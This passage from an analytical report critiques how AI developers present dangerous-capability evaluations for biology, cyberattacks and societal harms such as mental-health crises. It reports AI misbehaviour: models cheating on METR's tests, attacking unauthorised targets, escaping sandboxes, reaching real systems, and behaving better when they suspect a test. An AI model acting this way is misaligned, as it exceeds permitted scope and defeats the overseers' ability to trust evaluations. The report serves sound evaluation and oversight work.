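Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That is much more worrying than a modest improvement over the last model, although the comparison slightly favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

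### How the format of a test hid an improvement

The same virology test shows how much a minor detail can matter. SecureBio designed it to measure whether a model can identify what went wrong in an experiment. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting.

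SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which several answers may be right and the model has to pick exactly the correct set. Both scores were lower, at 35% for o1 and 44% for o3, but o3 now led by nine points and got about a quarter more questions right than o1.

Suppose, for example, that each question comes with five statements. In the single-answer version, a model only has to pick the most convincing one. It can do this by recognizing that one statement is right or that the other four look wrong, and a random guess succeeds one time in five. Any further ability to judge the remaining statements doesn't raise its score. In the multiple-response version, the model has to judge all five correctly, and a random guess succeeds about one time in 32.

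A small improvement in judging each statement therefore produces a larger improvement in the overall score. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time will get all five right on about 35% of questions (0.81^5). At 85% per statement, it will get about 44% of questions right. These results match the scores of o1 and o3, but the calculation is only an illustration because real mistakes are not independent. An attacker's problem is also more like the harder version, because someone with a failed experiment may have made several mistakes and has to find all of them.

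Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That may be right, although 59% is a surprisingly low ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which could have affected the scores, and without intervals nobody can tell how much of the tie was luck. The format probably explains most of the change, but these figures can't prove that it explains all of it.

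OpenAI had stated that it used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But the report needed one more sentence warning readers that this easier format might not distinguish between two strong models. OpenAI gave a clear explanation of this kind for another test in the same report.

### A current example: GPT-Rosalind-6

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only which questions the model will answer and who can ask them. The following comparison with STREAM is this report's interpretation, not an official score.

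The elicitation evidence is the best part. One test, which OpenAI created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. The two models have identical weights, so the 15-point gap can't come from a difference in knowledge. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives roughly 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. A reader who saw only the raw scores would have thought Astra much less capable, but its lower score came mostly from refusals.

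OpenAI deals with this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0% this way, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" ability, while its raw score is below the threshold. The method is crude, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but it errs on the side of caution. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would be better. OpenAI had one for GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner quotes its account of two experts using a "railfree" model to look for new biological threats.

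On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of the scores in Astra's own system card. SecureBio had run the test with web search on, but the models in the comparison had been tested without it. The correction lowered the score from 61.6% to 59.2%. The difference is small and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it shows why a company should list the tools available to every model in a comparison, including older ones.

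Infobae reports that the 78.3% comes from the most frequent answer in 32 attempts, which is a useful detail. A range would also help, because 85.0% is not far above the 80% line. If the test had 100 questions, for instance, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 78% to 92%. Readers therefore need the number of questions to judge whether the model has crossed that line.

OpenAI describes fairly well how it builds its tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, four of which OpenAI had also used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI explains that one test consists of 108 questions adapted from a public set. It says that scientists with doctorates wrote another, with three questions on each of 52 procedures they had used themselves, and that independent experts reviewed it. OpenAI also says it kept some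 of the questions unpublished so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

The baselines are harder to judge. Infobae's headline, that the model answers more risky questions, is true compared with Astra. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the same questions, so existing customers are getting a more cautious model. Readers also need to know why OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, because a threshold based on experts' average score would mean far more than one chosen as a round number.

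Threat relevance is the weakest part. Tests of hard-to-find practical knowledge are a good way to measure how much a model helps a novice, but novices can't easily get GPT-Rosalind-6. Its users are scientists at organisations OpenAI has approved, so the more plausible attacker is a skilled employee who misuses the model or passes on access to it. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it required customers of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to have controls against insiders. But a test of what textbooks leave out and how to fix failed procedures doesn't show how much a model would help someone who already knows both.

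The other problem is that all eight tests in the addendum's biological and chemical section appear, from their names, to concern biology. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card describes its tests more fully, and none of the six in the equivalent section concerns chemical weapons. The chemistry test in that card measures drug discovery, and OpenAI counts it among the model's benefits. On that kind of test, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6%, up from 28.9% for its predecessor. Progress in medicinal chemistry doesn't prove that a model is more useful for chemical weapons. But a company that publishes a joint rating for biological and chemical risk should say what evidence it has for the chemical half, because readers who see only the heading will assume that it tested both.

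These weaknesses don't cast much doubt on the "High" rating. OpenAI reported that the model crossed the threshold on three of four tests and applied the rating, so a slightly different score probably wouldn't have changed it. OpenAI's claim that the model is below "Critical", the next level up, matters more. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm. Mowshowitz doubted that the later GPT-6.2 models deserved a "Critical" rating for biology, but wasn't very confident. As models improve, a report should spend less space showing that they have passed the old threshold and more explaining why the company thinks they haven't reached the next one.

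### What a trial with people should disclose

Tests of a model alone can't show how much it would help a person. A novice may misunderstand good advice, ask the wrong question, or lack the manual skill to carry out the work. An uplift study, such as Heron's novice trial, measures that help directly.

STREAM's criteria are not enough for such a study, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They note that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial of AI help with planning a biological attack, and that such a trial is worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods. To judge one, readers need to know at least:

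- how many people took part, what they already knew, how the researchers assigned them to groups, and how many dropped out
- what the comparison group could use, and whether anyone in it secretly used a chatbot
- which models the other group had, with which safeguards, and whether anyone taught them to use the models well
- what the task was, how long people had, and how closely it resembles the part of an attack that worries the company
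- which result the researchers had chosen in advance as the main one, and how large an effect the trial could have detected
- the number of people who succeeded in each group, the range of uncertainty, and how far the others got.

The best-known example is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole series, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The difference was not statistically significant.

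The trial is too small to show that "AI gives novices no uplift", though a company with a model to release might be tempted to summarise it that way. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and those percentages come to about four people in the AI group and five in the other, so one more finisher in the AI group would have made them level. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

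"No significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced a gap this large, not that the researchers found the effect to be zero. If the AI had truly doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, because so few people finish in either group.

The separate tasks are more informative because many more people completed some of them than completed the whole series. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A modest benefit is most likely, but the interval also includes no effect. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen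 in advance. Quoting only the 1.4 or only "no significant difference" would be misleading.

The trial does rule out the possibility that mid-2025 models enabled most novices to complete the whole series, because far more than four people would then have done so. This is a reason to doubt the test scores from the same period. Gemini 2.5 Pro was matching or beating experts on written tests at about the time when novices with AI help were mostly failing in the laboratory, so a company that reports only written tests may be overstating the danger.

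However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, which were already more than half a year old when the result appeared. SecureBio has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, beat every model it had previously tested on several of its biological benchmarks, and OpenAI has released stronger models since then. The trial suggests that better answers to written questions may not help in the laboratory, but nobody can assume that they don't. People have also had another year to learn how to use these tools. To cite the trial as evidence that Heron is safe, Heron's maker would have to explain why Heron gives novices no more help than the 2025 models did. The obvious way to find out whether that is true is to run the trial again with Heron.

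## What should the cybersecurity part contain?

A company can test cyberattacks more directly than biological ones. It can't let Heron help someone release a pathogen, but it can build a real computer network and see whether Heron can break in. But a claim like "Heron took over a corporate network" is hard to interpret on its own, because the network may have had no defenders or Heron may have needed fifty attempts.

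### What each kind of test can show

The simplest cyber test is an isolated challenge. Testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. These challenges are easy to repeat and mark, so they are good for comparing models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used them since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

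A high score on isolated challenges is evidence of separate skills. A real attack may take dozens of steps on several machines, and a model that can manage each step may still fail to connect them. Isolated challenges also stop being informative once models solve them all. AISI has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

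Vulnerability discovery is more realistic because the model searches software that people use. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the software's makers can confirm that the flaw is real. For example, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

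However, a count of flaws is hard to interpret on its own. Eighty-one flaws could reflect a very capable model or a very long search, so the company should disclose how much code the model examined, what the search cost and how many false alarms it produced. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, so the number of working exploits is a more useful measure of how much the model would help an attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same testing system.

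A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. A model that finishes it can clearly plan and persist. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave it initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

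Companies should also explain why a model failed on a range. Mythos Preview at first couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The result was therefore little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that the model was bad at attacking factories and power stations.

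### What readers need to know about a score

For each cyber test, a company should report at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its refusals, classifiers and other safeguards were on
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
- the computing budget for each attempt, and whether the model was still improving when it ran out
- the tools the model had, including any other agents it could direct
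- any hints, such as source code or a description of the flaw
- whether defenders were active, and whether setting off an alarm had consequences
- how long the task takes a skilled person, and whether anybody actually timed one
- what counted as success, and how the testers scored cheating.

Safeguards can make the largest difference to test results. OpenAI tested Astra, with its protective filters on, on tasks involving known flaws in common business software. Astra refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Astra's score of zero is good evidence about its filters, but no evidence of what a thief could do with an unfiltered copy.

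The computing budget matters almost as much. AISI limits each isolated challenge to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) so it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. It allowed 100 million tokens on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. Heron's maker could make Heron look weak by stopping each attempt early, and readers wouldn't notice unless the company published the limit.

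Human completion times are often estimates rather than measurements. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its isolated challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If a company reports that Heron did "twenty hours of expert work", readers should know whether an expert actually spent twenty hours on the task or someone estimated that it would take that long.

### Three finishes in ten, then six

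AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to conclude that the success rate doubled.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, and it works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the interval is:

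(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% is well within both ranges.

Two intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison of the results is also useful. If the checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of the twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. That many attempts would be expensive, since each can use up to 100 million tokens.

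The later checkpoint was probably better. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early one, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Some people had used the early version's results to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. A company can prevent this confusion by naming the checkpoint beside each score.

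Reporting partial progress can also help. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. This average uses more of the evidence than the number of completed attempts, which is the same whether an attempt fails at step 2 or step 31.

### How a scoring rule can change the answer

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example of how much scoring rules can matter. METR used software tasks rather than cyberattacks to try to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR measures length by how long the task takes a person.

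GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids to get a better score. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
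|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. If OpenAI had published just one of them without the rule used to calculate it, readers could have misjudged the model by a factor of more than twenty.

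Deciding how to score cheating is even harder in a cyber test, because cheating can itself be a form of hacking. If Heron breaks into the program that grades its work, it has failed the task but shown a skill that should worry the company. The company should therefore report honest successes and successful cheating separately.

Two benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) differ in whether a model must exploit the intended flaw to succeed. Each ExploitBench challenge concerns a particular published flaw, but a model gets full marks if it runs its own code on the target in any of five attempts. In one challenge, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. ExploitGym would have counted this as a failure, because an AI judge checks whether the model exploited the intended flaw.

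### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. It applied the rating on 1 September, two days before release.

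Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warned that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

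OpenAI's tests on real products count for more. Its security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this mistake, since it could have mentioned only the final success. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

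The hours are a poor measure of effort, though, because Astra could direct up to 64 other agents at once. The 29 hours could represent as many as 1,856 hours of agents' work. The two successes OpenAI describes would be much more alarming if it had tried two products rather than twenty, but it doesn't disclose how many it tried.

OpenAI also hired Irregular, an outside security firm, to test Astra on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them (Wilson interval about 32% to 45%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (about 11% to 20%). Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore much more certain than the one between the Mythos Preview checkpoints. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

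OpenAI was probably right to rate Astra Critical, even though its published evidence doesn't strictly prove that Astra met the definition. The definition requires many hardened systems, but OpenAI reported successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results on its best-protected targets were negative. OpenAI also hasn't defined "many" or "hardened" precisely enough to settle the matter. However, popular browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully protected software, and a model that fails in a limited test may succeed with more time. Rating a dangerous model too low could leave it poorly protected, which would be worse than taking some unnecessary precautions.

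### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic's summary of its cyber results is much less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its executive summary that the model equals or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and that there is "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The summary doesn't define that phrase. It presumably means something beyond finding unknown flaws, because Mozilla has worked with successive Claude models all year to find and fix flaws in Firefox. Readers can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, whereas OpenAI's definition, though vague, gives critics something to test.

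Anthropic published more informative figures in November with Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The difference of about 150 flaws is very unlikely to be luck. But because the flaws were already public, the models may have learned about some of them in training, as Astra may have with ExploitBench. Anthropic could address this by reporting a separate score for flaws published after the training data ended.

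Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber challenges, which the Future of Life Institute catalogued, covered several skills, including reconnaissance and tool development. The results help readers see which part of an attack a model might speed up, while OpenAI's exploit benchmarks concentrate on one part. But a model that does well at each skill may still be unable to combine them, so the challenge results would be more useful alongside results from a cyber range like AISI's.

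Anthropic's decision to leave cyber out of the core threat models in its *Risk Report* (2026) is harder to defend. Mowshowitz mentioned the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. That argument has some merit, because organisations can often restore their systems from backups and fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

However, OpenAI's threat models suggest that some cyberattacks could be catastrophic. Its scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. A long outage at hospitals or in the power supply could also kill many people. Cyber ability also affects the risks that Anthropic does include. Its misalignment chapter lists sandboxes (closed environments for running models) among its containment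 measures, and a model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape from one. Anthropic already has the test results, so adding a cyber chapter would take little extra testing.

### Telling the software's makers first

When a model finds a flaw that nobody has fixed, the company can't simply describe it in a system card. Security researchers handle these flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose Heron finds such a flaw in a popular file-compression program.

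1. Staff at Heron's maker confirm that the flaw is real and check whether the program's maintainers already know about it.
2. The company reports it to the maintainers in private, with enough detail for them to reproduce it, and tells them when it plans to publish.
3. The maintainers judge how serious the flaw is, then write and test a fix.
4. They release the fix, and users install it.
5. The company publishes the details once users have had time to update, or when the deadline passes. Ninety days is a common deadline.

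The deadline exists because maintainers could otherwise ignore the report for years while users remained exposed. If the deadline passes without a fix, publishing warns users but also helps attackers, so researchers often give more time to maintainers who are making progress.

This procedure works well when a researcher finds a few flaws a year. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber. If checking each one took four hours, a single maintainer would need 152 working days, but a 90-day deadline allows only about 64. OpenAI included proposed patches, which helps, but someone still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, and may not have even one person free to do this.

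A company with hundreds of flaws to report should send the most dangerous first, remove false alarms and duplicates itself, and agree on a pace with the maintainers. It could also pay for some of the extra work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a dashboard on vulnerability disclosure and to a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects whose maintainers opt in. Asking first is sensible because it lets maintainers prepare for a large number of reports.

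Going slowly also has dangers. Anthropic relayed a finding from an unnamed security firm that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest. Attackers may be able to use those models too, so a company can't assume that a flaw will stay secret until the maintainers get to it.

While the flaws remain unfixed, a system card can still give the number found, their severity and who judged it, how many the company has reported, how many the maintainers have fixed, and when the details will follow. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, their configurations, and the methods used. That was reasonable because some users may not have had a fix yet. Once users have the fix, the main reason for secrecy is gone, and OpenAI should add at least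 the names. The Astra card already has a change log, so it would be easy to update.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The tests above measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. A model can also attack a target that nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A report should cover both kinds of attack, because they create different risks and need different safeguards.

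If Heron becomes twice as good at hacking but always stays within its instructions, it is more useful to criminals, and the company needs better classifiers and stricter customer checks. If Heron's ability stays the same but it starts going outside its test network, customer checks won't help, because no customer asked for anything harmful. The company then needs better training, stronger isolation and someone watching who can stop the test.

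A model that is better at hacking can also be less likely to go after unauthorised targets. Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that it behaved far better in a test that gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after that target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

AISI got a less reassuring result from a different test. It simulated difficult cyber evaluations in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI included AISI's findings in the card, so readers can see how much Astra's behavior depends on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI's own test alone could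 have left them thinking that Astra never goes beyond its permitted targets. The wording matters because many users won't think to forbid something they don't expect.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Astra often considered the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, which it was, so it might have been more careful with real targets. But a model's belief that its environment is simulated is little reassurance, because AISI points out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

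Anthropic's results raise the opposite worry, that a model may look safer in tests than it is in practice. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the last two models is about four scenarios and means very little. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving well when it thinks it is being checked, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

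For these tests, a company should publish the number of runs, the exact instructions about what was off limits, whether the targets were real, how often the model's output expressed suspicion, and any real system that the model reached. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three break-ins in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments involving a third party, so readers also need to know who ran the environment and how they checked that it was cut off from the internet. These facts belong in the model's system card as well as in an incident report. Otherwise, a customer who reads only the card might see a reassuring percentage from a simulation and not learn that the same model had broken into a real company.

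## What should the part on societal harms contain?

Much of the evidence about societal harm appears only after release, so a system card published on launch day can't contain it. Heron's maker can find out before release whether Heron can break into a network, but not whether people will come to depend on it emotionally, because hardly anyone is using it yet.

### Six harms and their measures

Experts have no widely accepted list of societal harms, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. That study uses seven categories, including energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. The six harms below cover most of what companies and their critics discuss.

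| Harm | How Heron might cause it | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Heron rates job applicants lower because of their names | Partly. Public tests exist, but the harm depends on how people use the model |
| Persuasion and influence operations | A government uses Heron to run thousands of fake accounts | Partly. Experiments can measure changes of opinion, but nobody has agreed how large a change is dangerous |
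| Child safety | Someone uses Heron to groom a child or edit abuse images | For known images, yes. For grooming, no |
| Emotional reliance and mental health | A lonely user stops seeing friends | No. Companies write their own definitions |
| Surveillance | A police force uses Heron to search private messages for critics | No |
| Effects on work | Employers stop hiring junior staff | Not for a single model. Economists can measure employment, but can't easily trace a change to Heron |

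Of the societal harms, companies can best measure uploads of known child abuse images because they can compare each file with a database of confirmed images, but no such database exists for emotional reliance.

### Why tests before release aren't enough

One successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, so it makes sense to test the limits of what Heron can do. For societal harms, it matters more who uses Heron, how often and for how long. An adult who once asks Heron for advice about a break-up will probably be fine, but a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to it for four hours every night may not be, even if each answer looks harmless on its own. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, similarly says in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that persuasion might be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian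 states.

There is also no obvious level of persuasiveness at which Heron becomes dangerous. A persuasive model can talk people into a conspiracy theory or, as researchers at Cornell and MIT found, out of one, so a limit on persuasiveness would prevent both.

Tests can also give a misleading picture of real use. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had changed ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that fell short of the company's standards dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a reduction of only 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% in the test and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, they were much closer, at 61% in the test and 65% in real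 use.

OpenAI had chosen conversations that models tend to handle badly, and it warned that the error rates didn't represent normal use. The test was a good guide to real-world improvement for one harm and a poorer guide for the other two. Readers could tell only because OpenAI also published estimates from real use.

### What a company can count

Public health agencies have a similar problem with diseases. They publish how common a disease is, how doctors found the cases, how often the diagnostic test is wrong, which groups the disease affects and whether it is spreading. Heron's maker could publish the same kinds of facts about emotional reliance.

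Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic found 12,614 cases by matching known images and 2,018 with a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 reports concerned dangers such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

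The breakdown is useful because a match with a known image is much more certain than a classifier's prediction. But Anthropic doesn't say how many images or users it checked, so readers can't tell how common the problem is. If the number of reports doubled next year, the cause could be more abuse, more users or a better classifier.

Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months but did not break that number down by reason. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed about 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Anthropic could find out by checking a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed.

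### How OpenAI arrived at more than a million people

In the same October announcement, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or unhealthy attachment in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
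| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows could count some people more than once. The total could be between 1.2 million and nearly 3 million people.

The two percentage columns are easy to mix up. heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the announcement, gave the 0.15% as a share of conversations, although OpenAI had given it as a share of users. One user may have dozens of conversations a week, so the two shares could be very different. In the suicide row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit ones.

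A weekly rate also doesn't show how long people's problems last. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are always different people. In the first case they would need long-term help, while in the second most would be going through short crises. OpenAI also gave no figures by age, so readers can't tell how many are teenagers.

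The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some probably turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress. To study whether ChatGPT contributes to the harm, OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less.

OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing numbers that could be used against it. According to OpenAI's litigation update, a California court has since combined several mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding.

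The estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced them. A 2026 follow-up by OpenAI focused on helping ChatGPT recognise and respond to danger that becomes clear only over time, rather than on new rates. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because it kept refining its definitions and methods. It could solve this by using both the old and new methods for a month and publishing both results.

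### How false alarms can outnumber real cases

OpenAI can't ask clinicians to read every conversation, so it needs an automatic detector. When the thing it looks for is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the true share of users in crisis, s the share of those users the detector catches, and f the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The share of flagged users who are really in crisis is then:

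sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.15% and the detector catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of other users. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag 1.08 million and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only 12% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users instead, 57% of its flags would be right.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote, where it compared its task to testing for a rare disease and said it had to tolerate some false positives. But it didn't publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected its estimates for them. Suppose 0.15% was simply the share of users flagged. If the detector caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be (0.15% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.056%. That is 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the detector instead raised no false alarms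 but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million.

If the detector checks each message separately, people who send more messages are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. The heaviest users would then look more distressed than everyone else even if they weren't, and a company might wrongly conclude that heavy use causes distress.

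Clinicians can estimate how many flags are false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the detector missed a tenth of 1.2 million people, clinicians who checked 10,000 random unflagged users would expect to find only one or two of the people it missed. Clinicians may also disagree about what they read. Those who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A company should therefore publish its best estimate, a range, and the results of these checks.

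### What developers leave to outsiders

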